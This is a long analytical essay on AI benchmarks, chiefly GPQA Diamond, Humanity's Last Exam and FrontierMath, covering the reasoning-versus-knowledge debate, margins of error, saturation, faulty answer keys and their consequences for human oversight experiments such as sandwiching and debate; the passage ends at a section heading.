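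Some questions seem to test only reasoning but depend on a convention. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of models' solutions to HLE physics questions, describes one about metal fatigue that requires assuming a maximum number of load cycles. The answer key uses ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice. A solver who picks one million and calculates correctly still gets the question wrong.

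### The dispute over GPQA

Many people who use GPQA describe it as a reasoning test. When Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from its main index in September, it called the set "an exceptional scientific reasoning evaluation". Others seem less sure how to classify it. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA's report on one of its models, describes it as a test of scientific reasoning but lists it under "Knowledge and STEM". *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which collects tests for AI agents, also describes it as a reasoning test but lists it under knowledge.

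The newsletter From the New World argues that it is "evidently false" to call GPQA a test of reasoning. GPQA's makers chose questions that intelligent people from other fields couldn't answer. If reasoning ability were enough, those people would have done well, so the newsletter concludes that the set measures highly specific expertise. On this view, a high score shows that a model has absorbed a lot of specialist knowledge, and companies shouldn't present it as evidence of superhuman reasoning.

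The argument shows that reasoning isn't enough to answer the questions, but it doesn't show that people can answer them by recall alone. Chemists learn methods as well as facts, and a physicist may lack either. The non-experts could also search the web, which contains many chemical facts, and they still scored only 34%. The critic could fairly reply that they didn't know which facts to look for.

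A comment under the newsletter's article suggests that recall isn't enough even for specialists. A reader with a PhD in organic chemistry discusses a question about methylcyclopentadiene whose answer is 16. The reader suspects that most PhD chemists would have had to write out the possibilities to get the answer, and that some would still have failed. These chemists would know the relevant chemistry, so for them the question mostly tests reasoning. However, this is only one question, and the reader called it "excellent", so it may not be typical.

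### What would settle it

The two views predict different results when solvers get more help.

| | If GPQA is mostly recall | If GPQA is mostly reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers think for longer | Little gain | Large gain |
| Solvers can search the web | Large gain, if the facts are online | Little gain |
| Someone supplies the missing fact | Large gain | Little gain |
| Researchers compare models' scores with those on a pure recall test | Strong correlation | Weaker correlation |

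A higher score after longer thinking is less clear evidence of reasoning in a model than in a person. A person who doesn't know how many tendons a bone supports won't find out by thinking about it. But a model that writes at length may recall facts along the way, so its improvement may not come from reasoning.

Tests of models with web search give mixed evidence. In Han and colleagues' results on GPQA, web access hardly changed the agents' scores, which could mean either that the questions test reasoning or that the models already knew the facts. On HLE, one agent gained a great deal from searching, so it evidently lacked many facts that it could find online. The gain seems to be smaller for newer models. LLM Reference, a site that tracks published scores, lists Claude Mythos 5 at 59.0% on HLE without tools and 64.5% with them, citing Anthropic, though the tools may have included more than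 web search.

The most direct test would be to give non-experts the missing fact. Researchers could give one group of non-experts the plain question, another the question with the fact they need, and a third the question with an equally long but irrelevant fact. If the needed fact raised the non-experts' corrected score from about 12% to near the experts' 53%, GPQA would mostly be testing what they know, but if the score hardly moved, it would mostly be testing how they reason.

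Deciding what counts as a fact is the difficult part. In the five-squares question, Jacobi's theorem is clearly a fact, and someone who knows it still has to do most of the work. "Apply the theorem once for each value of the fifth number" is also true, but it reveals the main idea. The researchers would have to write hints that supply knowledge without doing any of the reasoning, and specialists would probably disagree about some of them.

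Correlations are hard to interpret because models that are better at one thing are usually better at everything. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026) gave 29 models HLE's text-only multiple-choice questions. They used a statistical model that estimates each AI model's overall ability, each question's difficulty, and how sharply each question separates strong models from weak ones. A single general factor dominated the results. Subject labels such as physics or chemistry explained only 3.5% of the variance in the main patterns of answers. Once they accounted for overall ability, two questions from the same subject were hardly more alike than two from different subjects.

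Sharma and colleagues call the dominant factor a "general reasoning factor", but their results don't show that it is reasoning. Companies tend to improve their models' knowledge and reasoning together, which would also produce one dominant factor. For the same reason, a strong correlation between GPQA and a recall test such as SimpleQA would be weak evidence that GPQA tests knowledge. A more informative test would compare models of similar overall ability to see whether the ones that recall more facts also do better on GPQA.

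The critic is probably right about people from other fields, who can't start on the questions without knowledge that takes years to acquire. The argument is weaker for specialists and for models trained on the same textbooks, because they may have all the facts and still make reasoning errors.

### Studies that sort the questions

Most work separating reasoning questions from knowledge questions is in medicine. *Disentangling Reasoning and Knowledge in Medical Large Language Models* (2025) starts from MedXpertQA, in which experts had labelled 1,861 questions as reasoning and 589 as knowledge. The researchers trained PubMedBERT, a small language model for biomedical text, to predict these labels, then used it to sort the questions in other medical sets. Across all the sets, only 32.8% of questions came out as mainly reasoning, compared with about three quarters of MedXpertQA under the experts'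 labels.

To check the sorting, a medical expert labelled 100 questions from the other sets without seeing the program's labels. The paper describes the program's performance as comparable to a medical expert's and acknowledges that the task is subjective. This result calls for some caution because the reasoning questions were much longer, and a program could do fairly well by labelling every long patient history a reasoning question, even when a doctor would recognise the disease from the first two lines.

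Another approach is to assess the answers instead of the questions. In *Can large language models reason about medical questions?*, Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2022) had experts examine the reasoning that models wrote out, and found that OpenAI's InstructGPT could often read the question correctly, recall expert knowledge and reason with it. Experts can spot a correct fact followed by a bad deduction, which a label on the question can't show, but they have to read every answer.

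*Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) also scores models' knowledge and reasoning separately, then checks which score is more closely related to accuracy. On the medical benchmarks, it was the knowledge score in all but one comparison. This agrees with the 32.8% figure, though the two studies used quite different methods.

Physics questions in HLE seem to involve more reasoning. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* began with 144 physics questions that required a short exact answer. The researchers read each one and removed those that didn't need several steps of physical reasoning, such as questions about the exponents in little-known theories. That left 99, or 69%. They found that 16 of these 99 still had a wrong or physically impossible answer in the key. The medical study used a different standard, so 69% and 32.8% are only roughly comparable.

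### HLE-Diamond

HLE's organisers also made HLE-Diamond, which has 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) has used it in place of the original HLE since October. Each model takes the test once, without tools.

| | Reasoning | Knowledge | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 58% | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 78% | 50% | 64% |

The separate scores show that Opus 5.5's somewhat higher overall score on hard academic questions comes entirely from knowledge. With 500 questions in each half, a gap of eight points is probably more than luck.

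Scale AI says on its HLE leaderboard page that HLE is meant to test both depth of reasoning and breadth of knowledge. This fits the split better than a common description of HLE, found in Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*, which says that the original questions require "genuine understanding rather than information retrieval". The hummingbird question plainly doesn't fit that description.

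The two halves may not be equally hard, so the table doesn't establish that current models reason better than they remember. HLE filtered its questions using models from 2024. Models have since become much better at long chains of reasoning, so many questions that were hard then are now easy, but obscure facts may still be just as obscure. Even a model trained on everything public may have no way to answer a question that depends on an unpublished result. Wrong answer keys may also be more common in the knowledge half, since another specialist can redo a calculation but may be unable to find a source for an obscure fact.

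The announcement from Artificial Analysis doesn't explain how the makers sorted the questions into two halves. Specialists might have labeled each question by how they would solve it, or a program might have sorted the questions by wording or length. If the makers used models' results, for example by labeling a question as reasoning when models improved with more thinking time, the sorting itself would create part of the difference between the halves. Until the method is clear, it is safer to compare models within one half than to compare the halves with each other.

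### What a supervisor can check

Suppose a model answers "six" to the hummingbird question and cites an anatomy paper. A supervisor with no training in biology can check the answer by finding the relevant sentence in the paper, without repeating the dissection. They still have to judge whether the paper is reliable and describes the same bone.

To check the answer 29,010, the supervisor would have to follow the argument or break it into parts they can check. They could look up Jacobi's theorem and recalculate a few of the 89 terms, but they might still miss a gap between the steps. For example, a model that didn't account for the zeros might divide the whole total by 32 and get 890,400/32 = 27,825. That is a plausible whole number, and all the arithmetic behind it is correct.

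Long arguments also give the supervisor more chances to make a mistake. If they judge each step correctly 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they will judge all 20 steps of an argument correctly only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). With the same accuracy, they would judge a single fact correctly 95% of the time.

An oversight method can therefore work well on one kind of question and fail on the other. Asking the model for a source and a quotation helps with the hummingbird question but helps little with the five squares question, because the quotation would only confirm the theorem.

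A debate might do the opposite. An opponent who notices the missing zeros can suggest trying the faulty method on 5 instead of 2024. Counting negative numbers, 5 has 112 solutions, so the method gives 112/32, or 3.5, which can't be a number of solutions. The supervisor can also list the valid solutions by hand: five 1s, or a 2 and a 1 with three zeros, which can go in 20 different orders. The total is 21, so the supervisor can see that the method is wrong without understanding Jacobi's theorem. In a debate about the hummingbird, if neither side can produce a source, the supervisor only hears two different numbers.

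An average over a mixed set can hide such differences. If a method adds 30 points on recall-bound questions and nothing on reasoning-bound ones, it will add 15 points on a set with equal numbers of each. Researchers might then wrongly expect it to help with long arguments. Reporting results separately for the two kinds would prevent this, if researchers sort the questions by what makes them hard for the supervisor. A specialist may remember the answer to the question about the two firms, but a supervisor who has never studied economics has to follow the derivation.

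## How much can a few hundred questions show?

GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, mainly because of the cost. Writing and testing all of GPQA's questions, including the many left out of Diamond, cost $120,000, or about $600 per Diamond question.

Other specialist sets are small for the same reason. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives the example of CUAD, 510 contracts that law students labelled and experienced attorneys reviewed, at an estimated cost of $2 million. FrontierMath has around 300 problems and took more than 60 mathematicians to write.

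### The margin of error

A model's score depends partly on which questions happen to be in the set. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error,

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *p* is the score and *n* is the number of questions. For a score of 65% on Diamond it is √(0.65 × 0.35/198), or 3.4 points. UK AISI's *GPQA*, a page in the UK AI Security Institute's library of tests, lists exactly this error for GPT-5.1, which scored 65.2%.

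A 95% margin is about twice the standard error (1.96 times), so the 65% score could easily have been anywhere from 58% to 72% with another 198 questions made the same way.

| Number of questions | Margin at a score of 65% | Margin at a score of 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 198 (Diamond) | ±6.6 points | ±3.0 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.0 points | ±1.4 points |
| 2,500 (HLE) | ±1.9 points | ±0.9 points |

Halving the margin takes four times as many questions. For Diamond that would mean 792 questions, at a cost of roughly $480,000.

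Scores for single subjects are much less certain. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports several models' Diamond scores by subject, and the figures are consistent only if the set has about 19 biology questions, 93 chemistry questions and 86 physics questions. In biology, OpenAI's o1 scored 69.2% and its o1-preview 65.9%. That 3.3-point gap is smaller than the value of one question, and each score has a margin of error of about 21 points.

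The formula also becomes unreliable when the set is small or the score is close to 0 or 100%. A model that answers everything correctly gets a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that it would never miss a question. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, a slightly more complicated formula that avoids the problem. For 189 right answers out of 198, it runs from 91.6% to 97.6%, while the simple formula gives 92.6% to 98.4%.

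The top models on GPQA Diamond score too close together for their order to mean much. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* lists the three best models in September 2026 at 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%. The first and third are one and a half questions apart, which is possible because such scores can be averages over several runs. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists a different model first, at 96.3%, with third place one point, or two questions, behind.

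### Do companies' own scores hold up?

Epoch AI compared developers' reported Diamond scores with its own scores for the same models. It used the best model it had tested from each developer.

| | Reported | Epoch's test | Difference | Epoch's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 3.2 |
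| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 2.7 |

No difference is larger than one standard error, and Epoch concludes that systematic exaggeration is rare.

The comparison is somewhat too generous to the companies, though. Epoch's standard error includes the luck of which questions are in the set, but both scores come from the same 198 questions, so any difference due to chance must come from variation between runs. If Epoch ran Llama 4 Maverick 16 times, as it does with most models, its figures imply that a single run varies by only about 1.9 points. The difference of 2.8 points is then about one and a half times that variation, which chance could still produce, but less easily.

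Mistral's figure came from an outside tester that the company endorsed. Of the seven companies that reported their own scores, six reported higher scores than Epoch found, and the average difference across all seven was 1.1 points. Six or more of the seven would be higher about 6% of the time by luck. Some companies may have chosen settings that suited their models, but seven scores aren't enough to tell.

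The way a test is run can change a score by much more than this, and the standard error doesn't cover that. Anthropic reported 65% for the Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024, while Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs, with an error of 3 points. Epoch attributes the gap to differences in how the two tests were set up. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes how testing programs differ in prompt wording and default temperature (the setting for how randomly a model chooses its words). Some weak models scored around 15%, well below what guessing would give, because they didn't write their answers in the required format.

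### Comparing two models on the same questions

Two models usually find many of the same questions hard. If a set happens to contain unusually hard questions, both scores fall, and the difference between them changes much less. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore recommends pairing, which means subtracting one model's result from the other's question by question. The standard error of the difference is then

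√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2*r* × SE₁ × SE₂)

where SE₁ and SE₂ are the two models' standard errors and *r* is the correlation between their results on individual questions. For two models that score about 65% on Diamond, it is 4.8 points without pairing and 3.4 points with a correlation of 0.5. The improvement costs nothing, but it requires each model's result on every question, which companies rarely publish.

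Asking each question several times also helps, because it averages out the randomness in a model's answers. Miller calculates the smallest difference between two models' scores that a test with 198 questions would detect 80% of the time. It is 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 with ten. These figures should be 12.9 and 6.8, because the example uses 1/9 instead of 1/12 for the variance left after pairing. More answers per question can't remove the uncertainty that comes from having only 198 questions.

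Miller suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions, enough to detect a difference of three points. With the slip corrected, about 730 would be enough, which is still almost four times as many as Diamond has.

### How many judgments an oversight experiment needs

Oversight experiments are harder because the answers come from people, and a person asked the same question ten times won't give ten independent answers.

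Suppose people judge answers correctly 70% of the time with one method of supervision and 80% with another. Researchers usually want an 80% chance (the experiment's power) of detecting such a difference, while accepting a 5% risk of finding one that doesn't exist. If all the judgments are independent, each method needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2)/(0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290

judgments. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The two methods together need 580 judgments. At half an hour each and GPQA's rate of about $100 an hour, they would cost $29,000.

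| Accuracies to tell apart | Judgments per method |
|---|---|
| 70% and 90% | about 60 |
| 70% and 80% | about 290 |
| 50% and 60% | about 385 |
| 70% and 75% | about 1,250 |

Diamond has fewer than 290 questions. If each method gets one judgment per question and the analysis doesn't pair the results by question, researchers could reliably detect an improvement from 70% to about 82%, but not a smaller one.

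Small experiments still find ten-point differences, sometimes by luck. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) compared human debate with consultancy, in which one person argues for a single answer that may be wrong. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancy (*p* = 0.04). If the true difference is ten points, a repeat of the same size would reach significance only slightly more than half the time.

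### Judgments that aren't independent

Pairing can make Diamond's 198 questions enough to detect a ten-point difference. Each question goes to one judge under the first method and a different judge under the second, so its difficulty affects both methods. The experiment needs about 204 questions instead of 290 if the two judges' results have a correlation of 0.3, and about 147 if the correlation is 0.5. Diamond is large enough if the correlation is at least 0.32.

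Researchers can also collect several judgments of each question, which averages out differences between judges. But they learn less from five judgments of one question than from one judgment each of five questions, because more judges won't show how a method performs on questions outside the experiment.

Using the same judges repeatedly causes a similar problem, because some people are better at judging. In the debate experiment, the top two judges were right in all 36 human debates they judged between them. The significance test treated every debate as independent. If good judges happened to do more of the debates, some of the ten-point difference may come from the judges.

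The cost of such clustering depends on how many judgments each person makes and how strongly they are correlated. If each judge works with only one method, the number of judgments has to grow by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

where *m* is the number of judgments per person and *r* is the correlation between two judgments by the same person. With ten judgments each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, and the 290 judgments become about 550. In the 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, four people answered 100 questions each with the model's help. Even a correlation of 0.05 would make those 400 answers worth about 67 independent ones. If each judge instead uses both methods, on different questions, differences in skill mostly cancel out.

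Questions can form clusters too. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions on 588 passages. Miller found that accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error, so the test is about as informative as one with 1,000 unrelated questions.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) avoided clustering by judge by giving each person a single debate. Each person answered the question before and after the debate, so the two answers are paired by both judge and question. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (38 to 53 right answers from 92 people), a statistically significant gain. They also report that the benefit carried over to related claims, but accuracy on a related claim asked afterwards rose by only eight points, which was far from significant. With about 90 people, a real gain of that size could easily look like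 luck. The 100 items also come from only ten topics, so they are not fully independent.

The remedy is to choose the number of people in advance. Using a power analysis, Recchia and colleagues estimated that their experiment with 192 people had an 85% chance of detecting even a small difference between the accuracy of people helped by the model and the accuracy of the model alone.

### Why the gap shrinks when new people try the questions

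Diamond keeps questions that expert validators answered correctly and most non-experts missed. Some of those results were due to luck, so because of regression to the mean, new experts will tend to do worse on these questions than the validators did, and new non-experts will tend to do better than the first group.

An extreme case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose every draft question is equally hard, with experts having a 65% chance of answering correctly and non-experts a 34% chance. Ignoring the exception for clear mistakes, the validators' scores on the questions that pass Diamond's rule are 100% for experts and 20% for non-experts, a gap of 80 points. When new people try the same questions, experts score 65% and non-experts 34%, a gap of only 31 points, because the selected questions are no different in difficulty from the rejected ones.

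Questions do differ, so selection helps somewhat, but the available figures suggest that it helped less than the validators' scores imply. LabIndex, a catalogue of benchmarks, gives the expert validators' accuracy on Diamond as 81.3%. The figure is below 100% because of the exception for clear mistakes. If it averages both validators, about 74 of the 198 questions got in through that exception. In 2024 OpenAI recruited new experts with PhDs to answer Diamond, and they scored just under 70%, according to a news report that Human Progress quotes. UK AISI lists 69.7% as the human baseline and credits it to the GPQA paper, but the number probably comes from OpenAI's experts.

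The new experts therefore scored more than 11 points below the validators who had helped to choose the questions, and only about five points above the 65% that experts scored before any selection. Regression to the mean would produce a drop, but some of this one may have other causes. OpenAI's experts may have been less closely matched to the questions or less motivated, and a score of 70% on 198 questions has a margin of error of more than six points.

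LabIndex compares the best models' scores with the 81.3%, which makes the experts look better than they probably are. The same mistake can spoil an oversight experiment, because researchers who estimate the gap between experts and non-experts from the validators' scores will expect too much room for improvement and recruit too few people.

They need enough new experts and enough new non-experts. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications and how the developers recruited them. It recommends using a power calculation to choose the number of participants.

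### A small clean set or a large noisy one?

For the $120,000 that GPQA cost, organisers could have had 600 questions at HLE's rate of $200 in prize money per question. If 15% of those had wrong answer keys, and no model matched a wrong key, a true difference of 10 points between two models would shrink to 8.5. Detecting the smaller difference takes about 1.4 times as many questions, so the 600 would work as well as about 430 with correct keys. Even with 29% wrong keys, the rate that FutureHouse found in chemistry and biology, they would work as well as about 300. On precision alone, the larger set would still be better than GPQA Diamond's 198 questions.

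That makes a large set the better choice for ranking models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 benchmarks and found that the larger ones were better at telling the top models apart. (Part of this follows from their method, which judges gaps between scores against an estimated error that shrinks as the set grows.)

The small set is better for studying oversight. Adding questions reduces random error but doesn't correct wrong answer keys. HLE's budget also didn't cover testing by non-experts, and we would learn little about oversight from an experiment with 600 questions whose answers non-experts can look up.

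A small question set can still contain many errors. Epoch AI's audit of FrontierMath corrected errors in 42% of the problems, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Scores rose, but the models' ranking stayed broadly the same.

Whatever the size of the set, researchers can publish the result for each question along with the average. Others can then pair these results with their own, allow for clustering, and recalculate the scores when someone finds an error in the answer key. Question-level results also help find these errors. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) used them to flag suspicious questions in nine benchmarks, and up to 84% of the flagged questions that experts reviewed were faulty.

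The records need to be fairly complete. A Stanford database has results from 19 AI systems on 1,792 of the HLE questions that Phan and colleagues collected, but 61% of the entries are missing. That leaves about seven answers per question, too few to say how hard any one question is. Two of the systems have an average score of exactly zero, probably because data are missing.

Publishing full answers also makes leaks more likely. The Stanford database withholds the questions' wording for this reason, though it shows answers. Epoch AI publishes models' responses to Diamond but makes visitors solve a puzzle first, to keep out programs that collect training data.

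## What becomes of a set once models outscore its experts?

Experts with PhDs scored just under 70% on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's o1 passed that score in 2024, and the best models now score about 96%. The set remained a useful test of ability for roughly another year, because models' scores still differed and had room to rise. It became a problem for oversight researchers sooner, because sandwiching needs experts who know more than the model.

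### How fast the scores rose

GPT-4 had the best score on Diamond in 2023, 38.8% according to Akhtar and colleagues. The table shows some of the models Vals AI has tested since then.

| Model | Released | Score on GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 50.3% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 73.2% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 84.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 91.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | February 2026 | 95.5% |

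GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% when Artificial Analysis tested it, missing about seven of the 198 questions. Vals AI has archived the test and no longer runs it on new models, and Artificial Analysis now counts it, like the original HLE, as a legacy test.

Diamond no longer separates cheap models from expensive ones either. In Vals AI's results, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 94.4% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 93.4%, although Fable's output costs 13 times as much. Fable's successor comes first in a ranking based on nine newer tests, described in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

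Scores on HLE have also risen quickly, from below 10% at its release, but still have room to grow. By April 2025, the top score on questions without images was 18.6%, according to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)*. Artificial Analysis now puts Claude Fable 5 at 55.5% on such questions, and Anthropic has reported 59.0% for Claude Mythos 5 without tools. On HLE-Diamond, the newer selection, GPT-6.2 Astra came second to Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

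HLE's organisers never had a panel of experts take the test, so it is unclear whether models have outscored its experts. Each question's writer presumably knows the answer to it, but no single person could do well on both Biblical Hebrew and hummingbird anatomy.

### When a set counts as saturated

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated if it meets two conditions:

- the top models' scores are too close together to tell the models apart
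- the best score is near the highest that anyone could get

If only the first condition holds, they call the benchmark stagnated. HLE comes close to this in Artificial Analysis's tests, where the top three results are 55.5%, 54.9% and 54.4%. The margin of error on about 2,150 questions is two points, so the order means little, yet all three scores are far from 100%. (Two of the three come from the same model at different settings.)

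The definition leaves out human performance because many benchmarks have no reliable human score, and because a benchmark can still distinguish between models after they outscore people, as Diamond did.

To measure saturation, Akhtar and colleagues take the gap between the first and fifth models and divide it by the standard error of that gap. If the result is *R*, the saturation index is

exp(−*R*²)

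The index equals 1 when the first and fifth models are tied and falls toward 0 as the gap between them grows. An index of 0.7 or more is classed as high, and 0.9 or more as very high.

The result depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated. Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions with its square root so that large benchmarks don't look unsaturated merely because they are large. Diamond's 198 questions then count as 14. The table applies the formula with and without this adjustment, using Akhtar and colleagues' late-2025 scores and Vals AI's 2026 scores for Diamond, and the scores on Scale AI's leaderboard for HLE.

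| | Index with the adjustment | Index without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, late 2025 | 0.88 (high) | 0.16 (low) |
| GPQA Diamond, September 2026 | 0.97 (very high) | 0.64 (moderate) |
| HLE, latest leaderboard | 0.34 (moderate) | almost 0 (very low) |

Diamond became more saturated by either measure, but in late 2025 the adjustment alone decided whether the label was "high" or "low". (Akhtar and colleagues also list Diamond as having 564 questions, which would make its adjusted 2025 index 0.80.)

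The index also does not account for the second condition. Akhtar and colleagues treat the best score so far as the ceiling, so five models that all scored 20% would produce a very high index. They acknowledge this and say that such a benchmark may become useful again when a new kind of model comes out.

### What the plateau study found

Akhtar and colleagues began with 190 benchmarks named in 61 reports that major AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text-only benchmarks that had enough published scores and appeared in at least five reports, then added others to cover more languages and formats. The final 60 include GPQA, HLE and QuALITY. A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's properties, such as its age, its size and who wrote the questions.

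Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had a high or very high saturation index. Older benchmarks were somewhat more likely to be saturated (55% of those over five years old, against 43% of those under two), but the trend was not statistically significant. Expert-written benchmarks resisted saturation better than crowdsourced ones, though the crowdsourced ones were also older. Answer format made no clear difference.

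Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks with private test sets were about as saturated as public ones, so they rejected the idea that keeping questions private slows saturation. But only eight of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

The finding is still plausible, because secrecy stops a model from memorising the answers but not from learning the subject. When Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond from its index in September, it also gave more weight to private test sets, to prevent companies from gaming the results. Giving private sets more weight makes sense even if they saturate just as fast, because their scores are more trustworthy until they do.

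### The ceiling set by bad questions

If 5% of the answers in a key are wrong, a model can score above 95% only by matching some of the wrong ones. The table shows what GPT-6 Astra's score of 96.3% on Diamond, or about 191 answers marked correct, would imply for different numbers of errors in the key.

| Wrong keys among the 198 | Score of a solver who is always right | Wrong keys matched to reach 191, at least |
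|---|---|---|
| 4 (2%) | 98% | none |
| 10 (5%) | 95% | 3 of 10 |
| 20 (10%) | 90% | 13 of 20 |

A model can match a wrong answer key in several ways. It may have learned the same misconception as the question writer, perhaps from the same textbook. It may have seen the key, since copies of GPQA have circulated online for years. It may also work out what the writer meant despite a mistake in the wording, as experts did with the question about Kraus operators.

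When none of a question's options is right, a solver can still match the answer key by guessing. If 5% of the questions were broken in this way, a solver who knew the answers to the rest and guessed among the four options on these would average 95 + 5/4 = 96.25%. Astra's score is almost exactly that, so it doesn't by itself prove that Astra has learned to predict writers' mistakes.

In his NYU post, Rein argues that predicting such mistakes is itself a useful skill, so scores above the ceiling are still informative. He also thinks Diamond, unlike the unfiltered questions, can measure scientific ability past 74%. But he expected the meaning of further gains to change at some point. When the leading models are one or two questions apart, the difference may well come from a badly worded question.

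The ceiling also affects how to read a model's mistakes, because any wrong answer keys account for a larger share of its apparent mistakes as the model improves. Suppose 3% of the keys are wrong and models' answers match a quarter of those. GPT-4 matched about 39% of the keys in 2023, so wrong keys would account for only about 4% of its apparent mistakes. A model that gets 98% of the sound questions right would score about 96%, and wrong keys would account for about 54% of its apparent mistakes.

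If the 15.4% expert disagreement rate on HLE reflects wrong answer keys, a perfect solver would score about 85%. The corrections in HLE-Verified suggest a maximum closer to 75%. By these estimates, a model scoring 55% has 20 to 30 points left to gain, rather than 45.

Harder sets have the same problem. FrontierMath has two parts, a base set (Tiers 1 to 3) and the harder, research-level Tier 4. In May 2026, Epoch AI reviewed both parts with help from AI models, which flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. After a human review, the June update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Of the 50 problems in Tier 4, 19 needed correcting or removing. If all 19 faults affected the answer, a perfect solver would have scored only 62% on the original Tier 4.

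On the corrected Tier 4, GPT-6 Astra scored 98%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which means that it missed about one problem. Epoch AI had completed the original Tier 4 only in June 2025, by the dates that systems-analysis.ru gives. Most of its problems are private, so this is also an example of a private test saturating within a year and a half. (OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of the problems.)

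Coding tests have faults as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used set, are broken.

### What breaks in a sandwiching experiment

On Diamond the scores no longer fall in the order that sandwiching needs. They are now

non-experts (34%) < experts (70%) < model (96%)

Experts can't serve as the final check when they are wrong more often than the model. Suppose an expert is right 70% of the time, GPT-4 is right 39% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. When only one of them is right, it is the expert almost four times out of five. If the expert is instead compared with a model that is right 96% of the time, it is the model about ten times out of eleven.

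Researchers can still mark the results with the answer key, as Bowman and colleagues did in 2022. The first difficulty is that scores have almost no room to rise. A non-expert who copies every answer from GPT-6 Astra will score 96.3% without any oversight. By the formula used earlier for oversight experiments, showing that a method raises this to 98% would take about 1,500 independent judgments with the method and 1,500 without it. And if 5% of the key's answers are wrong, a method that led people to correct every real mistake would lower the measured score to 95%.

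Once a model outscores the experts, its disagreements with the answer key are harder to interpret. The model may have made a mistake that a good overseer should catch, or the key may be wrong, in which case the overseer was right to accept the model's answer. An experiment about catching mistakes has to tell these cases apart, and the people best placed to do so are experts who score lower than the model.

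Models find the errors in the key, but if they also repair it, the key may drift towards their answers, as with the audits of HLE. This could happen even in the fairly cautious version that *Fantastic Bugs* describes, in which a model does a first pass over suspicious questions to save the experts' time. The auditors also have to decide whether to trust an argument from a model that knows more than they do. The experiment was meant to study this same situation, so they would already need a reliable method of oversight to produce the key for testing such methods.

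This is less of a problem when a repair is easy to check. A mathematician who would need days to solve a FrontierMath problem may be able to confirm a missing condition in minutes once someone points it out, but a chemist deciding which of two products a reaction gives may have no quick way to check. Flagging errors with one company's model and then testing another company's would also help a little, though models trained on similar text will share some mistakes.

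### The experts in biology

On GPQA, experts' answers matched the answer key on most questions. Experts do far worse on some biology tests, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, where they scored 22%, lower than novices using AI.

The gap is wider on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 60.7% for GLM-5.2 and 60% each for Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reports that a score of 31% beats the median expert. If anything, the comparison favours the experts, because they answered only questions chosen to suit their specialities, while the models answered questions from every area.

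A median below 31% does little to confirm the key, since most experts disagree with it on most questions. Errors in the key can't easily explain the experts' low scores on their own, though, because they would lower the models' scores too, and these models match the key about twice as often as a typical expert. The models probably do know more about what the questions ask. But it isn't obvious who could judge whether the remaining 40% are the models' mistakes or the key's. The four models' scores are also very close, which could mean the models are about equally able or are nearing the highest score the key allows.

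### Using the old key with different participants

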